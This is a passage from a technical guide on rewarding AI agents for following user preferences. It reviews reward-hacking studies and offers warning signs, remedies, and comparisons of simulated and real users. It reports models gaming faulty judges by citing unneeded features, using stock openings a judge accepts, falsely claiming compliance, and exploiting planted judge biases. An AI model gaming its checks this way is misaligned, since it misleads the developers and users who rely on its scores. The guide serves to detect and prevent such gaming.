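An agent asking a question could claim success in the same way, for example by writing "As you requested, here is a short question" before a long one. A criterion that penalizes such claims should exempt anything the user's preference requires. For instance, a user who wants the agent to try before asking needs to hear what it tried.

### Training on deliberately degraded checks

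Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured the damage from different kinds of faulty check on a task where the true reward can be calculated exactly. A model with 4 billion parameters had to cite which of ten features, such as the user's role, explained why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The program is small enough to evaluate on all 124,416 possible requests, which makes the exact calculation possible. The true reward is high when the model cites the features that mattered and leaves out the rest.

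They trained the model for 150 steps with each faulty check and also scored every output with the exact check. The true score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two results for one check, they come from two runs.

| Check used in training | Final true score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 | The model improved |
| Do the cited features suffice to explain the decision? | 0.667 and 0.639 | It cited too many features |
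| Are the important features included? | 0.692 | It cited too many features |
| Is the stated decision correct? | 0.714 | Nearly every output passed, so learning stopped |
| Random errors in 5% of features | 0.821 | Little damage |
| Random errors in 30% of features | 0.641 | The signal became too weak |
| One rule of the program missing | 0.875 and 0.840 | Little or no damage |
| Similar features treated as one | 0.844 and 0.806 | Little damage |
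| A language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 | No measurable damage |

The second row is the clearest case of reward hacking. In the first of those runs, the faulty check gave the final model 0.940 while its true score had dropped to 0.667. The check couldn't detect unnecessary features, so the model cited about eight when three were enough. Its explanations didn't become noticeably longer, so a developer watching only length would have missed the change.

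Arunkumar and colleagues found that they could predict these outcomes before training. They wrote test explanations of known quality and measured each check's *selection error*, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. They also measured whether each check scored explanations too high or too low on average. The check on the stated decision had a selection error of 50%, no better than chance, and the check on sufficiency had a selection error of 21%. For the same selection error, checks that scored too high did roughly two to three times as much damage as those that scored too low.

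When the team repeated the experiment with other models and software, the sufficiency check caused a loss in all ten runs, and the loss exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. But the losses were between 0.02 and 0.10 points, compared with 0.22 originally, and the team couldn't explain why they were smaller. The exact ratio between optimistic and pessimistic checks is also very uncertain. Selection error is therefore better at predicting which checks are harmful than how much harm they will do.

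The measure is easy to apply to UserVille's printed rules. Among the 40 short sessions generated earlier, `answer_more` wrongly penalizes nine of the 36 that contain at least three questions. Its selection error across the 144 pairs of a compliant and a violating session is still only 4%, because it usually scores the compliant session higher. But the audit can reveal only the faults that its test cases contain. In comparisons between the 36 compliant sessions and one with three turns that each ask only "OK?", the selection error is 62.5%.

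### Warning signs

**The reward rises but the score from an independent check doesn't.** *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with rewards from either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 steps, an independent panel of three other models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. On medical questions, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Before training, the gap between the judges had looked much smaller, since the weak judge wrongly passed 10.3% of all criteria and the strong one 4.8%.

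On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The training reward did not indicate when to stop training. For preferences, an independent check could be a different judge, a person labelling a sample every few dozen steps, or, for formats, code. A second judge may share the first one's errors, so a human-labelled sample is still necessary.

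**Different users receive the same phrasing.** In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs came to use the same stock opening because the judge accepted it. An agent in UserVille should write differently for users who want short questions than for users who want detailed ones. If most messages begin to share an opening, a claim of effort or a set of answer options, someone should read a few of them. It also helps to track something the check ignores, such as the number of cited features in the access-control experiment.

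**The agent may ask fewer questions.** Silence can count as compliance, so the developer should track the number of questions for each preference. A decline is suspicious unless the user wants no questions. In the PPP run, the average number of questions per session on the software task rose from about 0.5 to 1.2, mostly low-effort ones. Medium-effort questions increased at first and then declined. Without the effort reward, both medium- and high-effort questions kept increasing, so the type of question matters as well as the number.

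GRPO compares scores within a group of sessions, so it has no learning signal when they all score the same. In the access-control experiment, the check on the stated decision gave no signal in 137 of 150 steps. When the reward checks a preference, identical scores may mean that the agent has learned the preference or that the judge passes everything, and only an independent check can distinguish the two.

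Developers can also automate some of the reading. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a test environment with biases planted in the judge, and a system that checks the recorded outputs for hacking. Gupta and Joshi report that models in such tests exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and that an auditing agent flagged all six runs.

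### Remedies and their evidence

The most direct remedy is to add accurate verdicts during training. Moya and colleagues tested this with a small model that had to replace digits according to given rules, while the check read only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a misleading hint that would pass the check if copied, and the model had seen examples of copying it. After ordinary GRPO training, 99.4% of its answers passed but only 2.2% were correct. The team then audited some of the passing answers to see whether they were actually correct, and adjusted training to make the false passes they found less likely. The model's answers were correct 97.2% of the time when all passing answers were audited, and 95.2% of the time when a quarter were. These audits were always right, whereas human labels of whether an answer is "detailed" would sometimes be wrong.

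| Remedy | Evidence from training | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Audit some passing sessions | Correct answers rose from 2.2% to 95.2% with a quarter audited (Moya and colleagues) | One small model and an artificial task |
| Alternate with an accurate check | Using it every tenth step mostly prevented early stalling (Egashira and colleagues) | Preventing collapse took every second step, and the trigger usually remained |
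| Use a stronger judge | About seven times fewer wrong credits (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Some exploitation continued, and the judge costs more |
| Use a judge that outputs only a verdict | No hacking in one run (Huang and colleagues) | Mathematics with known answers |
| Add criteria against self-praise and cut-off responses | The behaviour stopped (He and colleagues) | Examples only, and it covers only known exploits |
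| Train the judge on known exploits | Average false passes per run fell from 655 to 42 (Gupta and Joshi) | A new search still found exploits that worked |

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that a fixed template can't reliably earn the full reward. Each UserVille user has only one preference, so there is nothing to leave out unless the developer splits that preference into several criteria.

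Alternating the judge with an accurate check is unusually easy when code can determine whether a preference was followed. A developer who prefers to keep the judge for "no commas" could have code score every second batch, although using code throughout would be simpler. No accurate check exists for "simple" or "detailed" questions, so people have to do the audits.

These remedies don't help if the judge applies the criterion correctly but the criterion leaves something out. After Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the strong judge, judges using the medical rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts. When the same judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on what an answer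 should contain, and very little was on what it should avoid. UserVille's criterion for the multiple-choice user has the same gap, because it rewards a question for providing options even if none of them could be the right answer.

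## Checking the reward against real people

A question can meet UserVille's multiple-choice criterion and still be useless to the programmer with the time-series bug if none of its options mentions the setting they changed. Comparing a judge with labelled sessions shows whether it applies its criterion correctly, but only the person who stated the preference can say whether meeting the criterion satisfies them.

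### The PPP user study

Sun and colleagues recruited 33 people with programming experience through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. In each session, a participant worked on one real bug with one of three agents, without knowing which. They planned 300 sessions, 100 per agent, or about nine per person. Each session opened with a short description of the problem. The participant then answered the agent's questions or made further requests, and filled in a questionnaire at the end. Participants could see the full bug report and the reference fix, so they knew more than most users who report a bug.

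| | PPP agent | Same model before PPP training | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 3.75 | 3.45 | 3.79 |
| Problems resolved | 71% | 70% | 85% |

In 67.7% of the PPP agent's sessions, participants answered "Yes" when asked whether it matched their preferences, a higher share than for either of the other agents. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the others, and participants found the number of questions about right in 79% of cases.

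Training barely changed how many problems the agent resolved, so its higher overall score probably comes from how it dealt with people. The study doesn't show whether the adherence reward caused that gain, because PPP also rewards task success and asking easy questions. Sun and colleagues had trained an agent without the adherence reward, but the participants didn't use it.

In written feedback, participants praised the PPP agent for often respecting restrictive preferences, such as multiple-choice questions only. They also complained that its questions could be too general, too numerous, repeated or in the wrong format, and that it sometimes went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail. UserVille's criteria should catch a wrong format, but most would miss a question that is too general or repeats an earlier one, because they check only the question's form. One participant mentioned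 two-sentence questions, a preference that isn't in UserVille's pool, so some participants apparently judged the agent on preferences it had never been trained on.

### Why 67.7% and 89.26% aren't comparable

In simulation, the same agent's adherence score on the software task was 89.26. The two figures differ in almost every respect, so the gap of about 22 points is not a reliable measure of how much the simulator inflates the score.

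| | Simulated score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Naming the functions to edit | Fixing the bug |
| Preferences | Average over UserVille's 20 | Participants' preferences, apparently including some outside the 20 |
| Source of the verdict | Rules and GPT-5-Nano | The participant |
| Basis of the verdict | Fixed criteria, mostly for single questions | The participant's view of the session |
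| Sessions counted | Only those with a question | Presumably all |

The score ranged from 83 to 96 depending on which model simulated the user. The human figure is also imprecise. If it covers 100 independent sessions, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 77%, and the true interval is wider because each person probably rated several sessions.

Sun and colleagues could explain much of the difference inexpensively by having GPT-5-Nano apply UserVille's criteria to the saved human sessions. If it passed about 90% of them, the judge or its criteria would be more lenient than the participants. If it passed about 68%, the agent probably followed preferences less well with people than in simulation. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalized language models, similarly has a simulated user rank the transcripts of a real person's conversations in one condition, and hold and rank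 its own conversations in the other.

### Simulated and real customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, led by the same two researchers as the PPP paper. It used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and shop customers. First 451 people played the customers, then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

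The simulated customers were easier for the agent to deal with than real people. About 29% of the human customers' messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave details only when the agent asked and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o volunteered them in full sentences and needed three. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

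As evaluators, the models also rated the interaction more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. This leniency may not carry over to UserVille, where the judge answers a narrower question. The simulated users' cooperative behaviour is a more direct concern, because an agent that trains with users who always answer fully won't learn how to handle a programmer who answers only half of a question. A partial answer may force the agent to ask again, which breaks a preference for asking everything in one turn.

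This is hard to fix by instructing the simulator to behave like a person. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as they intended, but expressed too much uncertainty, and its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The study also compared people's judgements with τ-bench's automatic reward, which is 1 or 0. People judged 70.6% of the sessions with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. The reward was therefore almost useless for predicting whether the customer thought the task had succeeded.

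The reward may still have been right in some of those cases, because it checks whether the database ends up in the expected state, which a customer can't see. If the agent charges the wrong card, the customer may leave satisfied, but the reward is rightly 0. If the agent refuses a refund that the shop's policy forbids, the reward can be 1 even though the customer got nothing. Some τ-bench tasks also contain known errors.

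The reward also doesn't check preferences, so these percentages aren't error rates for rules that count questions. They support the more general point that an exact check of one thing can be a poor measure of how users see the session. Users can also better judge whether an agent followed a preference about questions, because every question appears in the conversation. Zhou and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to coding.

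### Differences between groups of users

An agent's success rate can also differ between groups of real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

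The simulated customers also represented some groups better than others. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and averaged the absolute gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Some of the gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the team sorted tasks by only five simulated runs, and a task that failed all five may have done so partly by chance. This can't easily explain the difference between the groups, because both did tasks from the same set.

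The team also examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and found the user responsible for 62% of the failures with real customers and 40% with simulated ones. The real customers misread instructions or followed only part of them. None of them stated a preference about how the agent should interact, so the study doesn't show that adherence judges favour particular groups. It does give developers reason to report human results by group and to recruit people who resemble the agent's intended users.

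### Whether training with simulated users helps real ones

A simulator can be unrealistic and still be useful for training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested this with copies of a small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they were trained with. One simulator was an ordinary model instructed to play a user, as in UserVille. Another was the same model further trained on messages real people had written to chatbots. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of assistants and chose the better response at each turn.

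| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the simulator based on human messages vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Human-message simulator vs role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training raised the first assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with the role-playing simulator it had trained on. This 20-point advantage over the untrained assistant shrank to 12 points with the simulator based on human messages, and disappeared with real people. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator therefore showed that some of the gain did not carry over, but still overstated the benefit.

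This is a serious reason not to assume that UserVille's gains transfer. However, Suh and colleagues used a judge's score for general response quality as the reward, and UserVille's users have more specific roles. When the role-playing users were given a persona and a real opening message, the assistant did better on a benchmark of real requests, though still worse than the one trained with the simulator based on human messages. The latter's advantage was smallest, and not statistically significant, for mathematics and coding.

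The two studies of simulator quality reach different conclusions about what makes a good simulator. Models trained to imitate users had some of the lowest similarity scores in the customer-service comparison, partly because they struggled to follow the detailed role instructions. A simulator that sounds like a person in open conversation may be bad at keeping to a goal and a stated preference, which UserVille requires.

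### Predicting when a user objects, and why

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant check of a simulated coding user as part of *TellOnce*, a system that turns users' corrections of coding agents into lasting rules. The simulated user reads a preference profile and the conversation, then decides whether to correct the agent. The team compared those decisions with the behaviour of five AI researchers at 790 points in real interactions. The researchers had corrected the agent at 357 of these points.

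The simulator objected at 95% of the points where a researcher had made a correction and stayed silent at 94% of the others. Its F1 score was 0.906. But its feedback matched the preference behind the real correction only 67% of the time, so it was much better at predicting when a researcher would object than why. Nearly half of the sampled points were corrections, which are probably rarer in ordinary use. If corrections occurred at 10% of points and the error rates stayed the same, about a third of the simulator's objections would be false alarms.

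UserVille avoids the hardest part of this because its judge is given the preference to check, but the judge must still apply that preference as the particular user would. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predict individual verdicts, using 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators. For each pair of chatbot responses, an annotator chose the first, the second or neutral. A generic judge matched the individual's choice 45% of the time for harmlessness and 50% for helpfulness, compared with 33% for random guessing.

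Showing the model eight of the person's earlier judgements, with their spoken reasons, raised the figures to 58% and 56% in the recommended set-up. People who often disagreed with the majority were harder to predict. The study didn't test how often annotators would repeat their own choices, so the highest achievable score is unknown. The models are also now old, and the annotators were judging general quality without having stated a preference. The result matters most for criteria like "detailed" or "simple", where each user has their own threshold, and hardly at all for "no commas".

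Outside raters aren't necessarily a better reference than a simulated user. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, two human annotators exactly matched the simulated user's satisfaction rating only about 37% of the time on a five-point scale. But the simulated user had full information about its character's needs, while the annotators rated the result from outside. The simulated user's ratings also separated successful results from failures better than an external judge's ratings did.

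### The case for simulated users

Training with people instead would be expensive. PPP's 200 training steps took 102,400 sessions, if each batch contained 64 tasks with eight attempts at each. Sun and colleagues paid participants $5 per session, or about $30 an hour. At those rates, the same training with people would have cost roughly $512,000 and taken about 17,000 hours, not counting repeat runs to test parts of the reward.

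People also can't give the agent eight independent attempts at the same task, because after the first they know which question is coming and may have lost patience. A simulated user starts each attempt with no memory of the others, so differences between attempts come mostly from the agent. Researchers can also rerun an old session when they change a criterion.

People gave the PPP agent higher scores than the model it started from, which is some evidence that gains in simulation transfer to real users. But simulations can exaggerate the size of an effect even when they get its direction right. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), results from simulated users suggested that methods for inferring style preferences would beat a baseline, but tests with people showed no benefit large enough to justify the extra computation. The simulated users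 had expressed their preferences in an exaggerated way, which made those preferences easy to infer. Preferences in UserVille are stated outright, so agents don't need to infer them, but its simulated users may still be more consistent than real ones.

Zhou and colleagues document the differences but still recommend simulators for broad comparisons of agents. They suggest then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

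### A small human audit

Participants should include people who would really use the agent. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) is a useful model. Its participants receive preferences about interaction, may add their own, and have to make sure the agent follows them. Assigned preferences test the existing criteria, while participants' own preferences test whether UserVille's pool contains what people want. The real corrections behind *TellOnce* include requests that the pool doesn't cover, such as removing temporary files before finishing. Participants should write down their preferences before the session, and someone should write a criterion for each one before seeing how the agent behaved.

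Each session needs three verdicts. The participant says whether the agent followed the request and points to the message that decided their verdict. A second person, the reader, applies the written criterion to the saved session without seeing the participant's answer. The training judge or rule then scores the same session.

Participants should answer the question about the preference before rating the agent overall. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found that outside raters' scores for many separate qualities reflected one general impression. Participants should also judge a few of their sessions again some days later. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), one annotator gave the same minimal chatbot greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. A participant's answer that changes like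 that gives the developer no reason to change the reward.

The developer should randomly assign participants to either the trained agent or one trained without the adherence term, and include both easy and hard tasks. It should start with the preferences that have the vaguest criteria. Testing six preferences on two agents, with 20 sessions for each combination, takes 240 sessions and would cost $1,200 at the PPP study's rate. The developer should keep sessions in which the agent asks nothing in the sample.

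Twenty sessions are enough to find common faults but not to measure rare ones. If a criterion fails to satisfy users in 20% of sessions, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the twenty will show the failure. If none does, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. With 120 sessions per agent, the difference between the two agents' overall adherence has a margin of error of about 12 points. These figures assume independent sessions, so having many participants do one or two sessions each is better than having a few do nine.

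**What disagreement should change.** The pattern of the three verdicts indicates where to look first:

| Training judge | Reader | Participant | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Not followed | The judge or rule, which gave a false pass |
| Fail | Pass | Followed | The judge or rule, which gave a false fail |
| Pass | Pass | Not followed | The criterion, which leaves out something the participant wanted |
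| Fail | Fail | Followed | The criterion, which is too strict |
| Pass | Pass | Followed, but a low overall rating | Another part of the reward, or the task itself |

When the check's result differs from a user's judgment, it is worth reading the session. If the same mismatch keeps recurring, that is a reason to change the check. If people who asked for "short" questions disagree about what counts as short, no single criterion will suit them all, so the agent's instructions and the criterion should include each user's own limit.

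The developer can test a revised check on the saved sessions, but should confirm it with new participants, because it may fit only the first group's complaints. If people rank the two agents in the opposite order from the simulator, the developer shouldn't use the simulated score to choose between them. If the order is the same and only the scores differ, the simulator is still useful for comparing versions, but the developer should quote the human figure when reporting how often the agent follows its users' preferences.
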